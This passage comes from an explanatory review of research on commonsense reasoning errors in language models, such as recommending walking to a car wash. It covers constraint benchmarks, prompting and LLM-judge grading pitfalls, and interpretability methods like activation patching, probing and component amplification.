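| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 | 28% |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded the human raters' selectivity of 0.867, and its lead is well within the margin of error. All ten models wrongly applied constraints more often than they missed them, so accuracy on the active versions overstates each model's performance by 0.043 to 0.111.

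The models also rank in a different order on selectivity. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the active versions but fourth on selectivity. It never missed a constraint, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the constrained action in both versions. GPT-OSS-120B also did this in 19 scenarios, and in another 14 it usually chose the easier action in both versions.

The constraints the models missed were mostly about presence. Only 16 of the 100 scenarios involve a presence constraint, but the group averages imply that these account for about 69% of all missed constraints. Capability constraints account for most of the rest, mainly because of Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. The models almost never missed validity, scope or procedure constraints.

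Models wrongly applied constraints of all five kinds, at rates between 19 and 28%, and the rate for presence was not clearly different from the others. The gap in missed constraints was large. Accuracy on active presence constraints was 25 points lower than on the rest, with a 95% interval of 17 to 33 points. Li and colleagues had not planned the breakdown by kind in advance, so it is less secure than their main results.

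This rules out the broadest explanation of the car-wash error, that unstated facts generally have too little influence, at least for these models. If that were the cause, they would also miss the fact that a shop is closed or does not offer a service. A link between short distances and walking is too narrow an explanation, because it does not explain why most of the models tested on large purchases did well. The cause seems to apply to errands that require bringing something along. It does not affect every model, since two made no errors on these scenarios.

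The weaker models do use the constraint when the prompt states it. All ten models answered correctly at least 95% of the time when the prompt included a clause stating the missing fact. Accuracy was higher with this clause than with an irrelevant one, by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B.

It is less clear why models apply constraints that have been removed. They may have a general preference for the cautious option. But the removed version differs from the active one by only a few words, so a learned association, such as one between "car wash" and driving, could also produce the error. The similar rates across the five kinds fit a general preference better, though different associations could produce similar rates by coincidence.

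### Prompts that are meant to help

Several studies have tried to correct the error by telling the model how to reason. In Jo's first study, instructions to state the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Telling the model about the user's car and where it was parked, without these instructions, produced only 6 correct answers out of 20. Writing out the task may help because it puts the constraint into the text before the model answers.

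Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. The study did not test this model without the instructions, so they may not have caused the correct answers. When Jo placed the same instructions inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product, the model answered correctly 0 or 6 times out of 20, depending on the user profile.

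Jo argues that other lines in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", make the model answer before it reasons. In one case, the model first answered "Walk" and then explained that the car had to be driven there. The explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also differs in length, role and content, and Jo did not separately test the order of answer and reasoning.

Neither study includes a question for which walking is the right answer. A prompt that directs the model to consider the car could raise accuracy on the car-wash question but also lead the model to recommend driving to someone who only wants a gift card. Li and colleagues tested for this on CORE-100 with four models and three instructions: to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, and to break the goal into steps. The only confirmed effect in the 12 comparisons was a 0.041 gain in selectivity for DeepSeek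 R1 with the instruction to break the goal into steps.

A fourth instruction told the models to imagine that the most conspicuous resource or place in the prompt was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then wrongly applied removed constraints 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on the active versions changed by only 0.3 points, so a test without removed versions would not have revealed this harm.

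CORE-100 may understate the effect of these instructions because it requires the answer on the first line, so any reasoning a model writes afterwards cannot change that answer. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, had both the only confirmed gain and the greatest harm.

On HOB, where models answer freely, listing the necessary conditions seems to have helped GPT-5.4. The share of active prompts that it answered correctly all ten times rose from 71.8% to 82.4%, and the share for removed prompts rose from 58.9% to 70.9%. A simple shift towards caution would have raised the first share and lowered the second. Llama 4 Scout instead shifted towards the easier option. Its share fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on active prompts and rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on removed ones. Its overall score improved by 6.6 points, even though it missed more constraints.

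*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, by some of the same researchers, reports very different results. It tested the same kinds of instruction on ten models and found that accuracy on removed versions fell by 28 to 65 percentage points. Its 100 scenarios are called CORE100, but they predate the validated CORE-100. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to the error rate on removed versions. Each cell gives the result from this study, then the one on CORE-100.

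| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break the goal into steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +40.4 / +1.3 | +35.1 / −2.7 | +35.4 / −2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +56.9 / +1.3 | +53.4 / +3.6 | +56.5 / −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +46.8 / +0.3 | +44.7 / +4.9 | +48.1 / +1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +63.7 / −0.5 | +54.4 / −1.3 | +59.6 / +0.2 |

### How grading can create errors

Differences this large make it important to check how each study graded its answers, because free-form answers to these questions are hard to grade automatically. Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and marked every answer that mentioned both as ambiguous. It scored every prompt at 0%, so Jo replaced it with a program that looked for recommendations.

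HOB and the study that found large harm both used another language model, Qwen3-32B, as the judge. CORE-100 needs no judge, because a program reads the chosen option. Li and colleagues used the program's grades to check how a judge's instructions affect its grading. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers twice. When given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, GPT-5.4 matched the program on all 480.

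The second time, the judge also received a description of the scenario's constraint, such as the fact that a drive-through requires a vehicle. The description was the same for every version, including the one with the constraint removed. The judge still correctly graded all 360 answers to the other versions, but it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the removed versions as wrong. A judge with these instructions would make a model appear to almost always apply constraints that were not there, without changing the model's measured accuracy on versions where the constraint was active.

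The study that found large harm has the same pattern, and it does not specify what information about the constraint the judge saw when grading removed versions. There are other reasons to suspect the grading or the data collection. The study varied how many tokens models could use for reasoning. DeepSeek R1 has no such setting, so the requested limit had no effect on it. Yet its accuracy on removed versions was 17 to 20% in this part of the study, compared with 76% in the main test, while its accuracy on active versions hardly changed. The study also reports an accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6 at one limit, which is impossible.

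HOB's results support the same conclusion. When GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.1 Pro were told to list conditions, the share of prompts with the constraint removed that they answered correctly all ten times was 1 to 30 percentage points higher. The other study reports that the same type of instruction lowered their accuracy on such prompts by 34 to 45 points, even though its scenarios come from the same benchmark. HOB's judge was told when the constraint had been removed, but its grades on these prompts were still less reliable than on others. Two people who regraded a sample agreed with it 87% and 75% of the time on these prompts, compared with 89 to 97% on other prompts.

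Faulty instructions to the judge can't explain all of these results. They should have pushed accuracy on removed versions close to zero in every run, but without special prompts the models scored between 50 and 87%. If the fault exists, it probably affected only some runs. The results without special prompts also differ from those on CORE-100, in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly applied 40% of removed constraints in the earlier test and 18% on CORE-100, while GPT-OSS-120B's rate rose. The effect of grading can't be separated from the effects of the looser pairs and the different answer format using the published results alone.

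In both studies, these instructions made little difference to accuracy when the constraint was active, with changes of −8 to +11 points in the earlier study and −5 to +3 on CORE-100. Both also show that an instruction can do serious harm on removed versions, as it did when DeepSeek R1 had to imagine that a resource was unavailable. But we can't rely on the claim that all such prompts do so until someone regrades the stored answers against the right answer for each version.

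The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' explanation for the harm, that every instruction makes models mention the constraint whether or not it holds. This analysis uses the same grades. It also counts a mention whenever an answer shares two content words with the description of the constraint, and almost any answer about a car wash could contain "car" and "wash". The study's probes and activation patching avoid this problem because they use the models' internal activity and word probabilities instead of a judge.

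## Comparing internal activity across matched prompts

Changing a prompt can show what an error depends on, but not which component produces it. Activation patching helps find that component by copying part of the model's activity from one matched prompt into another and checking whether the answer changes.

### Activation patching step by step

A common example uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". To find out where the model represents the landmark, a researcher takes these steps:

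1. Run the model on the first prompt, the donor, and store the activity of one component at one token position.
2. Run it on the second prompt, the recipient, and record the log-odds of "Paris" against "Rome".
3. Run the recipient prompt again, but replace that component's activity with the stored version and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the new log-odds with those from step 2.

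Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as the share of the difference between the two prompts that the patch restores:

share restored = (*L*(patched) − *L*(recipient)) / (*L*(donor) − *L*(recipient))

Here *L* is the log-odds of the donor's answer against the recipient's. If *L* is +3 on the donor prompt and −3 on the recipient prompt, a patch that raises the recipient prompt's *L* to +1.5 restores 4.5 of the 6 units, or 75%. The share restored can be negative or greater than 1. It has no useful meaning when the two prompts give nearly the same log-odds, because the denominator is close to zero.

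*PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these techniques for non-experts, notes that researchers usually repeat patching across layers, token positions and pairs of prompts.

Ablation is simpler than patching, but it removes everything a component contributes. A head that helps the model recognise English text would seem important for naming the Colosseum's city, because removing it would damage almost any answer. A patch changes only what differs between the two prompts. Using "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the donor tests where the model represents the language, and using "The Louvre is in" tests where it represents the landmark.

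### What a pair of prompts can and cannot locate

The same property limits what patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It can't find a component that recognises political leaders, or one that makes the model answer with a country, because their activity is about the same in both runs, so swapping it has little effect even if the component is important.

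For the car-wash question, patching between a prompt where someone wants a wash and one where they want a gift card can't locate the components that respond to the short distance, because both prompts mention it. Locating those components requires a second pair of prompts, with the same errand at 50 metres and at 5 kilometres.

Small changes to a prompt can also alter more than one thing, as in the task where GPT-2 small identifies a recipient. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the right answer is "Mary", the second name in the first sentence. The table shows what researchers can locate using other versions of the prompt.

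| First sentence names | Giver | Right answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | Mary | John | The recipient's name and its position |
| Mary and John | Mary | John | The recipient's name only |
| Mary and John | John | Mary | The recipient's position only |
| John and Mary | Alice | John or Mary | Whether any name is repeated |

A researcher who used only the version in the first row might mistake a component that tracks position for one that stores names.

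### Comparing word changes with structure changes

To separate a narrow association from a broad mechanism, a researcher can patch activations between prompts that differ in one word and between prompts that differ in structure, then check whether the same components matter in both cases. For example, starting from "The student was paid by the landlord", one pair would replace "landlord" with "neighbour" and the other would make the sentence active.

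If the model has a narrow association between landlords and receiving money, the components found by changing the word should also matter in active sentences, but have little effect when "neighbour" is changed to "cousin". If the model tends to treat the first noun as the person who acts, the components found by changing the sentence structure should be much the same whether the sentence mentions a landlord, a neighbour or a cousin.

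Patching is harder when the prompts differ in sentence structure. "The landlord paid the student" is two words shorter than the passive sentence, and their tokens don't line up. If the same question follows both sentences, the researcher can patch at the question's tokens, which line up when counted from the end. This misses any activity that occurs only at the earlier positions.

Finding different components does not prove that the mechanisms are different. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small on the recipient task, where earlier research identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name into the answer. When they changed the giver's name in the second clause, they missed most of these heads. When they changed the two names in the first clause, almost every version of their method found all three. GPT-2 small relies on the name movers for all these sentences, so the difference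 came from which words they changed. They suggest that each choice traces different information through the model.

Finding the same components in both lists can also mislead, because heads that write the final answer will matter in almost any pair whose answers differ. Their appearance in both lists is therefore weak evidence about the cause. Overlap among earlier components is more informative. A comparison that doesn't depend on patching also helps, such as the overlap in task heads that Yang and colleagues measured with the logit lens.

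### Choices that change the result

Patching can test whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer by copying its activity from a prompt the model answers correctly into one it answers incorrectly. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the component's normal activity is necessary for the right answer, and the two tests often give different results.

Suppose an answer requires two signals, A and B, from different heads. Restoring A alone won't repair a failed prompt, since B is still missing, but breaking either signal will make a successful prompt fail. If either signal is enough by itself, restoring A repairs the failure, and breaking A has no effect because B remains. *PatchLens* says that an unchanged output means the relevant information lies elsewhere, but this is wrong when the component supplies one of two signals that the model needs.

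A successful repair is also easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's activity is enough to produce "Prize", even if the head is still copying the wrong word, because the restored activity already reflects the head's copying of "Nobel" in the donor run. Patches at later layers carry more of the donor run's processing.

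Some studies create the recipient prompt by adding random noise to the key words instead of swapping them for others. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of the feed-forward layers peaked clearly around layer 16, two to five times as high as with swapped words.

The noise may push the model into a state that it never reaches on real text. On ordinary prompts in the recipient task, the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small give 58% of their attention to the right name. They do the same for the new right name when the names are swapped, but with noise they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the name movers recovers all of the log-odds difference with swapped names, but only about half of it with noise. Research on errors usually starts from two real prompts, so it can avoid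 noise if the swapped words have the same number of tokens.

Some studies patch several adjacent layers together because patching a single layer has little effect. In GPT-2 XL, the largest effect of patching a group of three, five or ten layers was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. The result therefore applies to the group as a whole, not to its middle layer.

The output measure can change which tokens seem to matter. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with swapped words, patches at the last token of a landmark's name had 4.33 times the total effect of patches at its middle tokens when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when measured in log-odds.

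Measuring effects in probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the right name's score. When Zhang and Nanda patched with swapped names, the donor's answer started with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out, but both heads stood out when the effect was measured in log-odds.

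Log-odds can also make damage look like partial repair. In the example with values of +3 and −3, a patch that damaged the model enough to make both cities equally likely would give a value of 0, which the formula would count as 50% restored. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately, since a real repair should make "Paris" more likely and not just "Rome" less likely.

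### Probing and patching for an unstated requirement

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* applies these methods most directly to errors like the car-wash one. Li and colleagues argue that models represent the unstated requirement but that it doesn't influence their answers. Of the two open models they tested, Qwen3-14B made about as many errors when the requirement applied as when it had been removed, while GPT-OSS-20B made more errors when it applied.

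The researchers first trained a probe after every layer to tell the active version of a scenario from the removed one, using the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. They kept both versions of each scenario in the same fold of the data, so they never tested a probe on a scenario it had trained on. The best probe for Qwen3-14B was right 94.5% of the time, after layer 27, and the best for GPT-OSS-20B was right 88.0% of the time, after layer 20.

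They then patched at those two layers, replacing the recipient's whole residual stream at the last token with the donor's. The donor was the version of each scenario that states the requirement, and the recipient was the active or the removed version. They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and the tempting wrong one, in nats (natural-log units). The table gives averages over 100 scenarios and how often each model answered correctly without a patch.

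| Model | Version | Correct answers | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Active | 76.2% | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | Removed | 76.5% | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Active | 76.5% | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Removed | 86.8% | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

In Qwen3-14B, a shift of 6.38 multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 590, whereas the patch had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the requirement in a form that the rest of the network does not use.

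### Whether the probes detect the requirement

The conclusion depends on the probes having detected the requirement itself, but they may have detected differences in wording instead. The scenarios come from the Heuristic Override Benchmark, whose active and removed versions are only loosely matched. The removed versions may often share certain phrases, such as ones about collecting something or going along with a friend. A probe could learn these phrases from some scenarios and recognise them in others, even when the versions of each scenario are kept together.

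The accuracies at different layers add to the doubt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was already right 82% of the time after layer 2 and 87.5% after layer 4, and its accuracy barely rose after that. Inferring from an errand's description that the car has to come along probably takes more than a few layers. The probe for Qwen3-14B improved more slowly, from 77% after layer 2 to 90% after layer 16, which fits a gradual inference somewhat better.

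To check the probes, Li and colleagues compared accuracy on active and removed prompts and found differences of only 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points. This rules out a probe that works on just one version, but a probe that relied on wording would also pass. A better check would be to train the probes on the closely matched CORE-100 pairs, or to test how well a classifier does using only the words of the prompt.

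### Whether GPT-OSS-20B fails to use it

The evidence for the second part of the claim is a weak correlation and the failed patch. The correlation between the strength of the probe's signal and the gap in favour of the right answer was 0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B at the layers with the best probes. Li and colleagues had set 0.30 as the minimum for saying that a model uses the signal. They describe the highest value at any layer as below this minimum for both models, although it was 0.302 for GPT-OSS-20B.

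A weak correlation may not mean much, because the right answer changes when the requirement is removed. A model that used the requirement perfectly would strongly favour the right answer in both versions, whether the probe's signal was high or low. If the calculation covered both versions, the correlation for such a model would be close to zero. Comparing the probe's signal with the preference for the constrained action, such as driving, would avoid this problem. If the argument were right, the correlation should also have been stronger in Qwen3-14B, where the patch worked, but it was weaker.

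The failed patch is hard to interpret because the measured gap does not match GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour. The model answered 87% of the removed prompts correctly, but its average gap on them was +0.05, or nearly even odds. For Qwen3-14B, the gaps and accuracies agree fairly well. GPT-OSS-20B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the answer words' scores measured immediately after the prompt may be only weakly related to its final answer.

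If GPT-OSS-20B's gap is close to zero on the donor prompts too, there was no difference to restore, so no patch could have moved the gap much. Checking this requires measuring the gap on the donor prompts, which is also needed to calculate the share restored. Li and colleagues report the gap only for the recipients.

GPT-OSS-20B answered 94.1% of the prompts correctly when they stated the requirement, compared with 69.4% when they contained an irrelevant sentence. The stated requirement therefore affects the answer, but through a route that the patch missed. The information could stay at the tokens of the added sentence until the model reads it while writing its answer. Replacing the activity at the last token of the prompt would then have no effect.

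In Li and colleagues' distance experiments for *The Model Says Walk*, GPT-OSS-20B shifted towards driving when the car was needed and the model had to answer immediately. This is evidence against the claim that the model doesn't use the requirement at all. The paper draws conclusions only about behaviour, not about internal processing.

The choice of layer was also partly arbitrary. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B reached 88.0% after both layer 7 and layer 20, and every layer from 4 to 24 was within 3 points of that. Li and colleagues acknowledge that patching several layers might succeed where patching one failed. Their methods section mentions patches at other layers and positions, and a control with shuffled donors, but the appendix it cites gives no results for any of these.

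### What the successful patch transferred

The result for Qwen3-14B is clearer because something in the patched state has a large effect on the answer, though it may not be the requirement. By layer 27 of 40, the last token's state could already contain a preference for "drive", just as the neuron in the Nobel example already reflects the earlier head's output. The patch also replaced the entire state, so it doesn't show that the part found by the probe was responsible.

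Li and colleagues regard the small change on removed prompts as a sign that the patch affects only the cases that need repair. But if the patched state carried either the answer "drive" or the fact that the car is needed, it should push the removed version towards driving too. The average did move that way, but only by 0.84, far less than 6.38. Large shifts in opposite directions might cancel out in the average, or the layers after 27 might still take enough information from the rest of the prompt to outweigh the patch. Results for individual scenarios would help to distinguish these possibilities.

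Researchers could also patch in states from other donor prompts. If a state from a scenario about a heavy sofa improved the car-wash answer just as much, the patch would be transferring something general, such as a preference for the more cautious option. If a state from the version with an irrelevant sentence had the same effect, the stated requirement would not explain the improvement. To test whether the patch transfers the fact rather than the answer, researchers could use the logit lens to find earlier layers where "drive" does not yet have a high score in the donor's state, and patch those.

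### Components that compensate

Ablation and patching can make a component look less important than it is, because other parts of the network may take over when researchers disrupt it. If they ablate a name mover head in GPT-2 small, "backup" heads that normally contribute little start copying the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which such compensation replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a component that adds 2 to the log-odds would lower them by only 0.6.

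An effect of that size usually still shows up in log-odds, but researchers can miss it if they only count right and wrong answers. The failed ablation of the "cryptographic keys" feature measured accuracy, so it is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a partial one. Disrupting several components together can reveal a group whose members substitute for each other.

### When a patch creates its own route

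Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a component, such as a single direction in its activity that seems to represent a fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a patch can change the model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that stores an input *x* as three values, (*x*, 0, *x*). The output ignores the first value, doubles the second and adds the third, so it always equals *x*. Suppose the donor is 5, stored as (5, 0, 5), and the recipient is 1, stored as (1, 0, 1). A researcher patches only the direction that raises the first two values equally. The donor and recipient differ by 4 in the first value and by 0 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The first value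 never affects the output and the second is always 0 without the patch, so the patch can seem to show where the network represents *x* even though it changes the output through a value the network doesn't normally use.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in a feed-forward layer to represent whether the recipient's name comes first or second. They then patched it, removed the part of it that cannot affect the layer's output, and patched again. For comparison, they did the same with a direction in the residual stream.

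| What they patched | Fall in the log-odds of the original answer | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All activity in the feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the activity along one direction in the feed-forward layer had a large effect on the log-odds, but replacing all the activity in that layer had almost none. If the layer normally carried the information about position, the full replacement should have had a large effect too. The direction in the residual stream does much better on this test.

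Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They regard the result as a failure to find anything, because the feed-forward direction changed at most 4.2% of answers on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. Their criticism of the example is fair, but many studies rely on log-odds, where a 47% fall would look like a discovery.

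They also argue that the test rejects sound results. In the tiny network, the third value does carry *x*, and patching it gives 5. After they remove the part of that direction that can't affect the output, the patch gives only 1.8. This objection depends on leaving the direction shorter after part of it is removed. If it is restored to its full length, as they report Makelov and colleagues' code does, the patch gives 5 again and the sound direction passes. But because this network has only one output, the misleading direction passes too, so the example can't show whether the test works.

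The dispute does not affect the patches in Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, because these replaced the whole residual stream at one position. It would matter for a follow-up that patched only the direction found by the probe.

### Locating a fact and correcting it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption that the best place to correct an error is the component that patching identifies as its source. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they used patching with noise to measure how much the feed-forward layers at different depths contributed to the right answer. They then edited one layer at a time, using a method called ROME, to make the model give a false answer.

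The patching results did not predict where an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, the correlation between patching effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, patching had the largest effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 succeeded almost every time.

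Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that patching a single direction has the same effect as a certain kind of small change to a layer's weights, the kind that ROME makes. An edit can therefore make the model use a pathway it did not use before, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This makes a successful correction weak evidence about the cause of an error. For example, changing one layer might make a model recommend driving to the car wash even if its original recommendation to walk came from a different layer.

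Hase and colleagues also tried to make the editing task more like the patching experiment. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the prompt. The patching results then predicted success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using those results to choose the layer.

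## Failures traced to competing components

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 attribute errors to competition inside the model. In each account, part of the network favours the right answer, but parts favouring a wrong answer outweigh it. Much of the evidence comes from repairs, and a repair can succeed without showing what caused the error.

Tracing a failure to competing components depends on the components adding their outputs in the residual stream. Apart from a final rescaling, each one therefore makes its own direct contribution to the log-odds of the right answer against a wrong one. If three components contribute +2.0, −1.5 and −1.0, the total is −0.5 and the model answers wrongly. Multiplying the first contribution by 1.5 raises the total to +0.5, and so does removing the third. Both changes correct the answer, but they don't show whether the first component was too weak or the third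 too strong.

Finding a component that favours the right answer also means little, because among hundreds of heads and thousands of neurons a few nearly always will. As with selectivity, the finding is informative only if the same component favours the right answer on prompts with different right answers.

### Closing parentheses

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) looked for such components in seven models that complete a line of code. Each model is given an unfinished line such as "print(str(str(160" and has to close every open parenthesis. All the models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the whole answer is one token. Each number of parentheses is a separate task, and the prompts within a task differ only in a three-digit number.

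The researchers read each head's output with the logit lens and checked whether the right token scored at least as high as the other three. They called a head accurate on a task if it passed this test on at least 70% of the prompts. The table gives the accuracy of each whole model, followed by the number of accurate heads.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four | Heads accurate on one task | Heads accurate on two or more |
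|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 |

Of the 169 accurate heads, 145 were accurate on only one task. Neurons were even more specialised, with 4,517 accurate on one task, 17 on two and none on more than two. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models contain many separate mechanisms, most of which work in a narrow range and add noise outside it.

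Many of these components may simply favour one output regardless of the prompt. For example, a head that always gives its highest score to three closing parentheses is right on every prompt that needs three and wrong on all the others. It would count as accurate on one task, so accuracy on a single task can't distinguish a specialised mechanism from a fixed preference.

Head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama can't be explained this way. It was right almost 100% of the time on all four tasks, while the whole model averaged 96%. It attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. The same head in Llama 2, from which Meta developed CodeLlama, is accurate on only two of the tasks.

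Neurons are more restricted than heads, because a neuron can only add more or less of its fixed output vector, or reverse it. In one CodeLlama neuron, the vector raises the scores of the tokens for three and four closing parentheses and lowers the score of the token for one. When the correct token is one parenthesis, the neuron's activity averages −1.04, which reverses the vector and raises that token's score. When the correct token is four, the activity averages +1.29, which raises the score of four but also of three. Rai and colleagues found that some components reliably promote the correct token, but hardly any promote a token only when it is correct.

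The researchers then tried to repair the errors by amplifying the more reliable components. Their method, RASteer, ranks heads by how many tasks they are accurate on, and then by how well they promote correct tokens without promoting incorrect ones. It multiplies the output of the top heads by between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both the three- and four-parenthesis tasks. With up to 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on every task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Amplifying neurons had little effect, especially in the smaller models.

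### Whether the repair proves the diagnosis

The best evidence for the diagnosis is that RASteer amplifies the same heads on every prompt, yet accuracy on the easier tasks stayed almost perfect. If those heads merely favoured longer runs of parentheses, amplifying them would have made the models close too many on those tasks. The amplified heads must therefore together carry some information about how many parentheses are open, which the unaltered models underuse.

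That information may be less general than it seems. The 150 test prompts for each task share one template, so the whole test uses only four templates, and the researchers ranked the heads on the same four. A head could succeed by responding to the length of the line or to the number of times "str" appears. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial prompts may exaggerate how well the method works.

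They also tested whether amplifying 20 heads harms performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Llama 2 improved from 11.6% to 17.1%, and the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia each changed by about one problem. This is good evidence that the repair has few side effects, but it doesn't show that parenthesis errors in ordinary code have the same cause.

A second difficulty is that RASteer doesn't change the supposedly faulty components. The right answer wins once RASteer increases its support, but this would also happen if the support had been too weak and the opposition normal. It would help to compare the components' contributions on prompts that need two parentheses, which GPT-2 XL always gets right, with those on prompts that need three, which it always gets wrong. If faulty components cause the failure, they should contribute more against the right answer on the prompts that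 need three.

Different sets of heads can also produce the same repair. Rai and colleagues ranked heads a second time by activation patching. In Pythia, four heads from either ranking raised accuracy to about 100%, although the two groups had no heads in common. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten RASteer heads also gave about 100%, but accuracy fell to 4% when they added five heads that patching had found important at earlier token positions. Strengthening heads that matter for the task can therefore lower accuracy, so the model does more than add up independent contributions.

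GPT-2 Small is the clearest counterexample. Like GPT-2 Medium, it has one head that is accurate on four parentheses, and its most reliable heads promote right and wrong tokens about as often as GPT-2 Medium's do. By these measures it should be as easy to repair as GPT-2 Medium, but amplification didn't work, and Rai and colleagues could not find out why.

Amplifying 30 heads on short calculations raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7% but left GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition and subtraction. Amplification can only help where the network already contains a useful signal, so GPT-2 XL's failures on addition and subtraction may have a different cause from those on parentheses.

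The study provides good evidence that these models contain information about nesting that often fails to determine their output, but weaker evidence that faulty components cause this failure.

### The same task in different words

A model's accuracy on the same task can vary greatly with the wording of the prompt. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of the same words in different ways, its accuracy varied by a factor of four. Yet instructions and worked examples activate mostly the same task heads (73% on average), so the difference must come from how strongly these heads respond or from something else in the network.

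Task heads only identify the task, and other heads retrieve the answer, such as "Tokyo" for Japan's capital. To test whether instructions and examples produce the same signal, Yang and colleagues averaged the task heads' outputs over many prompts and patched the average into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Averaging removes most of the information about any particular answer. The averages from instructions and examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, whereas an average from questions about currencies did not. The effect ranged from 10% to 90% of the model's performance on a task, so for some tasks most of the performance must depend on other components.

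Fewer task heads were active on prompts the model got wrong, and their outputs were smaller. With worked examples added, the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose along with accuracy in 14 of 17 tasks. Both results could simply reflect clearer prompts, so the researchers also replaced the task heads' outputs on failed prompts with an amplified average from successful ones. This repaired some of the failures and raised the right answer's score in the heads that retrieve facts.

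The repair is hard to evaluate because every prompt in the test had already failed. Accuracy started at 0%, so even a patch that only disturbed close decisions could have raised it. Patching an equally strong signal from another task into the same prompts would show how many repairs depend on the right signal. Many prompts still failed with the amplified signal, so weak task heads can't fully explain the failures.

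Yang and colleagues gave the model programming problems in JavaScript and amplified the heads that produce the word "Python". At moderate strength, the model wrote Python 90% of the time, and at higher strength it just repeated "Python". Amplifying task heads can therefore override a prompt that the model was following correctly, and changing a wrong answer this way doesn't prove that weak task heads caused it.

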